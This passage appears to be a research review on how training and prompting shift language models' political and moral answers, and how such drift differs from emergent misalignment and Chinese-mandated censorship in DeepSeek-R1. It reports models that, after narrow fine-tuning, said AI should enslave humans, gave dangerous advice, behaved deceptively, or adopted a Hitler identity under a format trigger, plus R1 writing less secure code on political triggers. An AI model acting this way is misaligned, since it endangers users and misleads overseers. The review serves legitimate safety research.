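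The label may be part of the problem. In the United States, "libertarian" usually describes someone who favours free markets, so a small model might respond to that word and ignore "left-wing". Neither experiment tested the two words as separate labels, which would be a simple check.

The three models with at least 70 billion weights moved in the direction they were trained, by 0.9 to 1.8 points to the economic left and by 4.7 to 5.6 points to the right. Some of this difference may again be because the models had more room to move right, since larger models tend to start further towards the libertarian left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found the most libertarian-left positions in English, so tests in English, like these, leave the most room to move right.

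Models can follow authoritarian prompts, but they seem to have difficulty when a prompt combines authoritarian and left-wing views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* asked models to answer as someone on the authoritarian left and found that they followed the "left" part much more reliably than the "authoritarian" part on social questions. In the 2026 audit, however, authoritarian personas without a left-wing economic position had very large effects. *Navigating the digital spectrum* suggests that such combinations may be rare in training data, or that safety training may have altered them, but it doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

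### Explaining the uneven shifts

The best-supported explanation for the prompting results is that models that already lean left have more room to move right. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how far six models adapt their answers to the apparent politics of the person asking. The models' accommodation to a right-leaning questioner ranged from 0.060 to 0.092, and to a left-leaning one from 0.003 to 0.017. Models that leaned further left moved less when given a progressive cue, as expected if they were near a limit. For fine-tuning, room to move helps to explain GPT-3.5's 2024 results. It explains much less of the 2026 results, because GPT-4.1 started near the centre on economics and Gemma moved further in the direction where it had less room.

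*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews research in which models often gave left-leaning answers even to prompts designed to bring out conservative views. If earlier assistant training created that lean and made it hard to remove, rightward fine-tuning should shift a model less than leftward fine-tuning. On economics, GPT-4.1 moved 43% of the distance available on the right and 57% of the distance available on the left, which weakly supports this. Graham and colleagues also found that mixing in ordinary data weakened the rightward shift more than the leftward one, and they attribute this to GPT-4.1's initial lean. But the country music answers moved the model further than the hip-hop answers did, which is hard to reconcile with a general resistance to moving right.

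Alternatively, fine-tuning may gradually undo assistant training, so that even balanced data would let a model drift back towards the right. The balanced economics results fit this explanation. But balanced answers in an assistant's tone had almost no effect, and Alpaca's general instructions moved Llama-2-7B left, which both count against it. Repeating the paired experiments on a pretrained model would test both explanations, because it has no assistant training that could resist fine-tuning or be undone by it.

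A judge that scores every answer 0.1 too far left does so both before and after training, so the error cancels out of the shift. Judge bias can therefore explain a difference between leftward and rightward shifts only if the judge is more sensitive on one side. For example, a judge that scores firmly conservative answers as mild will understate only rightward shifts. Unequal sensitivity might explain why the judge's scores for Gemma disagree with Gemma's forced choices, but forced choices have a similar weakness if the right-leaning options happen to be more attractive. Using the judge's score for the training answers as the limit in the formula for the share of room used would partly correct for the judge's unequal sensitivity.

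The two training sets may also differ in strength. Researchers usually check this by comparing how far each set moves the model on the target issue, but sets that match on that issue can still have unequal effects on others. Answers praising classical music moved GPT-4.1 by 0.16 to the right on new questions about music, and answers defending popular taste moved it by 0.16 to the left. On other issues, the shifts were 0.03 for the classical music set and 0.16 for the popular taste set. The sets were very unequal as evidence about politics, because a taste for classical music is an ambiguous clue to how someone votes. Left-leaning and right-leaning datasets are seldom exact opposites, which is probably the most important reason that the direction with the larger shift varies across the paired results.

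Training a model that starts on the right would distinguish between some of these explanations. If rightward shifts were larger because the original model had more room to move right, leftward shifts should be larger in the new model. If the rightward dataset is stronger, rightward shifts should still be larger. To check whether the judge is more sensitive to shifts in one direction, the researchers could score the same answers with a method that doesn't use a judge.

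## Testing what training on a moral position does to political answers

A developer might train a model to care about animals, or to follow one ethical theory when it advises on medical dilemmas, without meaning to change its politics. People's moral and political views tend to go together, and a model could have learned this from what people write. Graham and colleagues found the link in the other direction: economics training changed GPT-4.1's answers to moral questions. Most of the evidence on whether moral views change political answers comes from prompting models rather than training them.

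### The moral positions

Utilitarianism is the view that an act is right or wrong depending on its total effect on everyone's well-being. A utilitarian would accept throwing ten people off a sinking lifeboat if that gave the other 31 a good chance of rescue. Deontology is the view that rules and duties can make an act right or wrong regardless of its results. A deontologist would refuse to hand an employee over to a murderous mob, even if the mob would then spare everyone else in the building.

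Moral foundations theory, which comes from psychology, describes five kinds of moral concern. Its standard questionnaire has statements for each:

- **Care:** hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do.
- **Fairness:** it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money and poor children nothing.
- **Loyalty:** people should stand by relatives who have done wrong.
- **Authority:** a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with.
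- **Purity:** disgusting acts are wrong even if they harm nobody.

The psychologist Jesse Graham and his co-authors called care and fairness "individualizing" moral foundations and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" ones, as *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Their 2009 study found that liberals scored higher on the individualizing foundations and conservatives on the binding ones, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025).

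### Giving a model a moral view by prompt

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested 12 models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5.2, using prompts and no training. They gave each model six moral questions with the answers already filled in, told it that these answers described its moral orientation, and asked for its opinion on a Political Compass statement. In each prompt, the answers either all endorsed or all rejected a given moral value. For utilitarianism and deontology, the questions were dilemmas based on historical events.

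The table shows the average position after endorsing a value minus the average position after rejecting it. A positive number means that endorsing the value put the model closer to the economic right, or to the authoritarian end of the social axis, than rejecting it did. In the "label only" version, the prompt only described the model as a person who strongly endorses or rejects the named value.

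| Moral value | Economic, answers in prompt | Social, answers in prompt | Economic, label only | Social, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | −2.15 | 0.89 |
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.26 | −5.47 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −6.54 | −4.26 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.02 | 8.61 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 2.91 | 9.12 |
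| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 0.76 | 7.17 |

After training on the utilitarian dilemmas, 11 of the 12 models moved to the economic right and the other didn't move. Only one crossed the economic midpoint and two crossed the social midpoint, so training models to endorse utilitarianism mostly made left-leaning ones less left-leaning.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with six abstract statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. On average, the models again shifted to the economic right (by 1.05) and toward authoritarian positions (by 4.01). The economic shift was much less consistent across models, with only four more moving right than left, so the authoritarian shift is better supported.

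The researchers suggest that utilitarianism goes with support for market efficiency and centralised regulation. If so, naming the doctrine should have worked about as well as showing the answers. For each of the five foundations, the name alone produced a larger social shift than the answers did. For utilitarianism, it produced a smaller shift, and the direction varied widely between models.

A more likely source is the particular judgements the model had to accept. Three of the six Oxford statements permit harm for a greater good, including torture of an innocent person and temporary political oppression. In one of the historical dilemmas, a police chief tortures a kidnapping suspect. A model that has just approved of these things could easily give harsher answers about punishment and state power, even if utilitarianism has no general link to the right. The other three Oxford statements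 say people should give up a kidney or a leg for someone else, or care about everyone on the planet equally. Conditioning models on each half separately would be an easy way to find out which half changes their political answers.

The moral foundations questions overlap with the political test too. Endorsing authority includes agreeing that men and women have different roles in society, and the Political Compass has a question about whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. But the label-only prompts contained none of the moral foundations questions and still produced large shifts, so overlap can't be the main explanation for the foundations' effect on political answers.

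The large shifts for care and fairness are weak evidence of how endorsing those values changes an ordinary assistant. Models that rejected care averaged +0.96 on the economic axis and −0.34 on the social axis, while models that endorsed it averaged −4.80 and −4.00. Most of the models were already on the libertarian left without any moral prompt, so much of the gap between the two groups may come from telling a model to reject care, which few developers will do.

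The deontology models' small leftward shift is also poor evidence about deontology's politics, because the models were mostly not reasoning from deontology when they answered. Each model gave a one-sentence reason for its political answer, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how far the reason rested on the assigned value. Care scored 4.36, utilitarianism 3.35 and deontology only 2.12.

### What a prompt cannot settle

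Yuan and colleagues told models to base their answers on the moral orientation in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning includes no such instruction, so a model trained on lifeboat dilemmas could learn only how to answer lifeboat dilemmas. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of training from the size of a prompted shift. The shift's direction may also be misleading, as it was with some of Graham and colleagues' few-shot prompts.

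Some prompts also tested which political positions models associate with a moral view, without asking the models to adopt it. When models predicted the answers of a person with utilitarian views, their answers shifted by 2.81 on the economic axis and 2.82 on the social axis. When they chose the positions a political strategist should take to attract such a voter, the shifts were 3.50 and 4.60. The strategist prompt probably brings out a stereotype because it asks for positions that would appeal to the voter.

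Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, got closer to the mechanism by changing models' activations. In each of 14 models, they computed a direction for each moral foundation by taking the average difference between the activations for short scenarios about that foundation and those for other scenarios. Shifting the activations along that direction changed the model's answers on a moral questionnaire as intended in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

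The study reports that the same pushes also moved the models' political ideology, with the binding foundations associated with conservatism, as they are in people. This is more informative than a prompt in one respect, because nobody asked the model to be consistent. However, the study measured political ideology with a single question. The seven pretrained models in the study already had separate directions for all five foundations, so assistant training did not create them. Fine-tuning on a moral position could act on these directions, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

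### The same links in people

Yuan and colleagues gave the dilemmas and the Political Compass to people from Britain and the United States, and compared 30 who mostly accepted the utilitarian acts with 30 who mostly rejected them. Those who accepted them were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian. People who mostly endorsed the deontological acts were 1.34 points further left and 1.52 points more libertarian than those who didn't. On average, all four groups were on the libertarian left.

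These directions match the models', but the groups are small. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of each difference is about 0.8, so the economic gap for utilitarianism would be no larger than its standard error. The models' economic shift was three times as large as that gap, partly because the prompts compared total acceptance with total rejection, while real people hold mixed views. These results give little reason to expect utilitarian training to move a model right on economics. A shift toward authoritarianism is more plausible, at least if the training dilemmas involve harming people.

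In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (April 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when people's moral leanings change. They had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with either a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, both built on GPT-4o. In half the dilemmas harming someone led to the best outcome, and in the other half it didn't. Comparing a person's answers across the two halves gives separate scores for deontological and utilitarian leanings.

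Each chatbot moved people towards its own view. In a first study of 124 people, the change was still clear two weeks later. A second study randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to a control group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. They all then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7.

The deontological chatbot made people's leanings more deontological, and this shift lowered their estimated agreement with ten of the policies. Agreement fell by 0.52 for abortion freedom, 0.44 for mandatory vaccination, 0.31 for allowing torture of terrorists and 0.22 for a ban on most private gun ownership. For the eleventh policy, the death penalty, only willingness to vote for it fell significantly. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect on views of any policy through utilitarian leanings.

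These estimates are less certain than those of the change in moral leanings. The study randomly assigned people to chatbots, but the evidence that a person's leaning affects their view of a policy is correlational. The control group also had no conversation, so some of the difference could come from chatting with any persuasive system.

Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern as a preference for inaction. They argue that someone worried about breaking a moral rule feels more responsible for a harm they approve than for one they leave in place. All 11 policies were new, so rejecting one meant leaving things as they were. The pattern isn't a move to the left or the right. It isn't libertarian either, because people became less favourable to legal euthanasia and legal prostitution as well as to surveillance and conscription.

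The survey and the chatbot experiment need not conflict. The survey compared different people, whose moral views are tied to their party, religion and friends. The chatbot changed one part of a person's thinking but not the rest of their life. Fine-tuning might work in either way. If a model treats deontological answers as evidence about the speaker, its political answers should move towards those of typical deontologists. If it learns only the reasoning, its answers should become more cautious about new policies from both sides.

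### Training a moral position into the weights

Few experiments appear to train a model on a moral position and then test its other opinions. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. It rewarded decisions and reasoning that followed a given ethical theory, using material built from 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. On unseen scenarios, the score for following the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. So a model can learn a moral theory well enough to apply it to new dilemmas, but this result doesn't show whether the training also changes its answers on political questions such as tax policy.

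In the closest test of spillover, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand invented documents, many written as institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent organisations and AI systems naturally have, and contained no moral commands. The researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density, which they considered a politically similar topic.

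The animal documents never mentioned humans, yet the model trained on them showed more compassion for humans than the control did on a 15-question test (p = 0.007). The difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions (p = 0.009). On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the trained model scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. Training didn't significantly change power-seeking, resistance to jailbreaks or general ability. None of these benchmarks measures political opinion, so the experiment shows spillover only from one moral subject to another.

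The factory-farming documents in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* had a much narrower effect, possibly because of their content. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants had a larger effect on the animal test than documents that praised concern for welfare without mentioning AI, as the persona explanation would predict.

Later training can weaken a value instilled by earlier training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model trained on documents about animals, then fine-tuned one copy on general helpful answers and another on programming. The starting model scored 60.2% for moral reasoning about animals. The copy trained on helpful answers scored 35.7%, and the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the starting model. On a broader test of moral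 reasoning in English, the starting model scored 58.0%, the copy trained on helpful answers 46.4% and the copy trained on programming 71.9%.

Neither dataset was chosen to teach a moral position, so a change in moral answers after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model learned a moral view from the data. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models made misaligned by training on trivia or code also changed their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire.

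### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test could use a few hundred private dilemmas with no policy content, such as whether to break a promise to a friend in order to help two strangers. Researchers would write a utilitarian and a deontological answer to each, matched in length and tone, and train separate copies of a model on the two sets. They would also use the usual controls for a spillover test, including a balanced copy trained on answers that explain both views without choosing one.

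The political test should report economic and social answers separately. It should also include the 11 policies from the chatbot experiment, each worded once as a new law and once as the repeal of an existing one. A deontological model whose answers oppose both versions has learned a preference for inaction, while one whose answers support whichever version the left supports has learned a left-wing leaning.

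The same approach would work for a single contested claim. Suppose researchers trained a model to oppose euthanasia on the ground that killing is always wrong, then asked it about the death penalty. A model that follows the principle should oppose executions too. If training makes the model more favourable to executions, it has probably learned to answer like an American conservative.

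## Telling political drift from general misalignment

If a fine-tuned model praises a dictator, its opinions may have moved to the right, or it may have become hostile in general, with its politics as one symptom. Developers can't tell which has happened by asking only about politics. The difference matters because balanced political data might correct a shift to the right but could leave a generally hostile model still giving dangerous medical advice.

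### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it hostile on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the training set had 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. After this training, GPT-4o wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively.

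*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the standard test, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Giving someone insecure code suggests malice only when they didn't ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues have since found that models that pass the standard test, including some trained on the legitimate requests, can still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the training data.

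General misalignment is less frequent than the best-known examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A referee in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper adds that the rate was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. At 3%, a batch of 30 answers has a 40% chance of containing no misaligned answers.

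### The political answers

Many of the test questions invite political answers. They ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what it really thinks about women and men. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used 44 of Betley and colleagues' prompts. Seven ask for opinions or preferences (including one about the model's political beliefs), five concern power, and three ask for opinions about humans. About a third of the prompts therefore cover subjects on which a political shift could also change the answers.

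Some of the answers sound far right, such as those Dubiński and colleagues mention from models that praised Nazis and one that wrote that women belong in the kitchen. Others don't match any party's views, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. Similarly, a model that Wang and colleagues trained on bad car maintenance advice recommended robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Models asked about historical figures may also name Nazis because they are among the most familiar villains in English-language writing. A model answering like a villain would probably name them whatever its views on taxes or immigration.

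Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Ordinary conservative and socialist opinions don't count, so a higher misalignment score doesn't show which way a model leans politically.

A single score also hides differences between misaligned models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including discrimination, deception and anti-human sentiment. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data and counted refusals separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Political lean isn't one of the eight, but researchers could add it because the benchmark accepts new behaviours.

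### Moral questionnaires for misaligned models

No one appears to have given models trained on insecure code a left–right questionnaire such as the Political Compass, so it is unclear whether they move right. Two studies that used moral questionnaires offer some indirect evidence.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models on insecure or secure code. Each model rated 30 moral foundations statements from 0 to 5 while playing 100 characters. Before training, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were 0 or 5, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The increase after harmless training was thus more than half as large as the increase after insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, however, secure code barely changed the share of extreme ratings (30% before training, 27% after),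 while insecure code doubled it to 60%.

These figures combine the two ends of the scale, so they show a move towards the extremes but not whether the models moved left or right. They also describe how the models play characters, and the models may answer differently as themselves.

Insecure-code training also made the answers less stable. Each GPT-4o version rated every statement ten times for each character. After insecure-code training, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 character-statement pairs, compared with two after secure-code training and none before fine-tuning. A researcher who asked this model each political question only once could place it at the wrong end of the scale. The model could still follow instructions, since it answered all 300 items correctly on a test of looking up numbers in a table.

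The second study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. It then measured whether their moral answers had moved towards the opposite of the starting model's. The answers tended to reverse after trivia training, and changed more weakly and less consistently after code training. A general reversal of this kind is different from a shift to the right, which should put more weight on the binding foundations.

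The results of the two studies fit a shift towards extreme or opposite opinions better than a shift to the right. A shift towards authoritarianism remains possible, since neither questionnaire directly measures support for state control.

### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues showed that insecure code is only one of many causes of broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers to the same questions did not.

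They then looked for what had changed inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any piece of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from text of the kind GPT-4o saw in pretraining. The search took four steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on the 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.
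2. They kept 1,000 features, chosen by how much their activity had increased.
3. They pushed the model's activations along each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.
4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active, to interpret them.

The strongest feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Activating it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

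None of the ten features represents a political ideology. Apart from the toxic persona, most concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. This suggests that emergent misalignment doesn't mainly work through the left–right directions that Kim and colleagues and Tam found in other models. But Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on harmful answers, so they could have missed a political feature that also changed. Two direct checks would be to measure a model's lean score while activating the toxic persona, and to measure the toxic persona's activation in a model trained on partisan answers. If the feature stayed inactive in that second model while its opinions moved, the shift would look like ordinary spillover.

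A referee for *Nature* offered a simpler explanation, related to the safety-loss account: narrow training might weaken refusal everywhere, because earlier research had found that a single direction in models' activations controls it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is not the full explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before this training, that version had a misalignment score of 7%, mostly from a few narrow subjects. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had far fewer refusals to lose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI does not protect a model either.

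The same referee doubted that the models had learned a misaligned persona, because only a minority of their answers were misaligned. The steering results partly address this doubt. They show that a feature tied to a type of character can cause misaligned answers, but not that the model takes on that character all the time.

### Reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment. They took a GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Using 120 correct answers about health instead, a subject unrelated to the insecure code, reduced it to 0.5%.

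Recovery may not always be so quick. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models into misalignment and back. The apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the training answers. The trivia and code study found only partial recovery, even though it used as many correct examples as bad ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia, then fell only to 0.43 after training on correct trivia. This test is stricter because it scores each model by the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt.

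A political shift may be harder to remove with unrelated data than general misalignment is. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the spillover persisted even when the political data was mixed with a large amount of general instructions. But Wang and colleagues trained on the harmless data afterwards instead of mixing it in, so the comparison isn't exact. A fairer test would fine-tune a politically trained model and a misaligned model on the same few hundred correct health answers. If the hostility disappeared while the political shift remained, that would be good evidence of two separate effects.

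### Harmless facts that add up to an identity

Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) describes a model that picked up political extremism from answers that contained none. Dubiński and colleagues, who reused the data, report that it has 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all ask for the answer in an unusual format. Another 3,000 examples are ordinary instructions and mathematics problems.

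When a prompt requested that format, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. Without the format, it identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally.

The model's new name is some of the clearest evidence for the persona explanation, because neither a loss of safety training nor a move along a left–right scale would give it one. The result also resembles Graham and colleagues' classical music experiment, in which training a model on a cultural taste changed its politics, but 90 facts about one man's life fit far fewer people than a taste for classical music does. A reviewer checking the training answers for slanted opinions would find none, because the politics comes from the person the facts describe.

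### Two challenges to the usual account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar prompts. They studied 12 combinations of model and training data, using insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and sport. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's activations for each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations for the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were.

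Prompts closer to the training data produced more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. For the starting models, the correlation was −0.07. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so the correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker than −0.73.

They also question whether there is a general direction for misalignment. The directions they extracted after training on medical and financial advice were very similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Format may explain much of this difference. Changing only the format of the training data, for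 example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

There is no such link with distance when a prompt directly tells a model to act evil, and Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona. This finding counts against the idea that the model becomes a villain in every conversation, but it is compatible with a character that appears only in some contexts, as in the Hitler experiment.

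A question's distance from the training data doesn't distinguish misalignment from political spillover, because both fade with distance. Researchers can still measure distance before training and use it to plan a test that includes both near and distant questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein question how common the effect is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, had them finish 240 sentences, and compared the results with those of copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs.

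The models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before the misalignment was detectable. In five of seven cases, stopping training at that point avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The researchers conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

This is useful advice for anyone training on code, but the low rate may not apply to other data. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying almost entirely coherent. Schreiber and Goldstein also found the effect harder to separate from the task when they trained models on medical data.

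Early stopping may be less effective against political spillover. In Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, opinions on other subjects moved almost as far as opinions on economics, which suggests that the two change together. But these results come from the end of training. Someone could test this by saving the model at regular intervals during training and plotting its economic opinions, its other political opinions and its answers to non-political harm questions.

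### Two tests for telling them apart

The first test is to reverse the political lean of the training data. Political spillover should then reverse too, while general misalignment should appear whichever way the data leans. The second is to ask questions that have no political side but could get harmful answers, such as what to do when bored or whether to skip insulin. General misalignment should make the answers worse, while political spillover should not change them.

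A model can show both effects, so it helps to separate them numerically. If R is the change in a score after right-leaning training and L is the change after left-leaning training, then:

part that reverses = (R − L)/2

part common to both = (R + L)/2

In the academic economics experiment, GPT-4.1's off-target opinions moved by about +0.20 after right-leaning training and −0.19 after left-leaning training, counting rightward as positive. The part of the shift that reverses with the direction of training (half the difference) is 0.195, and the part common to both directions (half the sum) is only 0.005. On the prompts that probed hard-left views, extremity rose by 0.20 and 0.26 respectively, so the common part is 0.23 and the reversing part is −0.03. The shift in average opinion therefore looks almost entirely like spillover, but the rise in extremity mostly doesn't. That rise isn't necessarily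 misalignment, since the academic tone may account for the common part.

The table applies the two tests to the main results. "Unknown" means that the study provides no suitable comparison.

| Training data | Does the political shift reverse? | Does non-political harm increase? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One political topic, GPT-3.5 | Yes | Unknown | Spillover, provisionally |
| Economics in an academic tone | Yes | No, after right-leaning training | Mostly spillover |
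| Finance | Yes | Only after right-leaning training | Mixed |
| Coastal or Southern sports teams | No, both versions moved alike | Unknown | Neither is established |
| Text in the style of Trump's tweets | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | No political lean to reverse | Yes | General misalignment |
| Unpopular tastes in the arts | No political lean to reverse | Yes | General misalignment |
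| Insecure code | No political lean to reverse | Yes | General misalignment |
| Facts matching Hitler's biography | Unknown | Yes, in the trained format | Mixed |

The finance result is the hardest to classify, because only the right-leaning version noticeably weakened the model's pushback against delusions and dangerous plans. That doesn't fit general misalignment, which should have affected both versions, or spillover, which should have affected neither. Rewriting the right-leaning answers to question the client more often, while keeping the same economic views, would show whether the cause is a habit of going along with users.

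The Hitler result is mixed for a different reason. His politics and his cruelty belong to the same identity, so a model that adopts it should fail both kinds of test. Training a second model on the biography of an equally cruel left-wing dictator would help separate them. The two models should then give different answers about political ideology but about equally bad answers to the non-political harm questions.

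Even in the economics experiment, the kind of extreme answer a model gave depended partly on whether it was trained to lean left or right. When asked only what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model attributed most remaining disparities to skills and preferences instead of discrimination, while Graham and colleagues found that left-trained models were more open to political violence. A test for general misalignment that includes questions about race or revolution will therefore measure some political spillover, so researchers should score those questions separately.

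## Auditing models trained under Chinese censorship rules

DeepSeek-R1 may be a real case of political training that did harm outside politics. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned places or groups that are politically sensitive in China, and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. Judging that suggestion requires some knowledge of the Chinese rules and how R1's censorship works.

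### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further.

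*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, gives more detail. Providers must filter all training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. This test applies to the model's direct output, so a company can't pass it by putting a filter around an uncensored model. Models must also answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to get illegal content, so they can't refuse everything political. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

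R1 came out before that standard took effect, but the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from February 2024, already covered how to answer questions about China's political system and history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite a report that the regulator makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Outsiders don't know how DeepSeek applied such requirements to R1.

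### Weights and filters

A company can censor a model by removing text before pretraining, by training the model to refuse or to repeat official positions, or by screening questions and answers while people use it. The first two methods affect the weights, so the censorship remains in any downloaded copy of the model. A screening filter affects only the service that runs it. Only censorship in the weights can spill over into the model's other opinions, so an audit has to distinguish its effects from those of the filters.

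Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes R1's censorship partly to its weights and partly to filters that DeepSeek's app adds. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1's answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western set of models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about American politics. If the two copies had the same weights, something about the hosting must explain the difference. Filters can't explain all of R1's censorship, though, because other researchers have found it in the downloadable model.

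### How much R1 censors

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. In the other cases, it refused.

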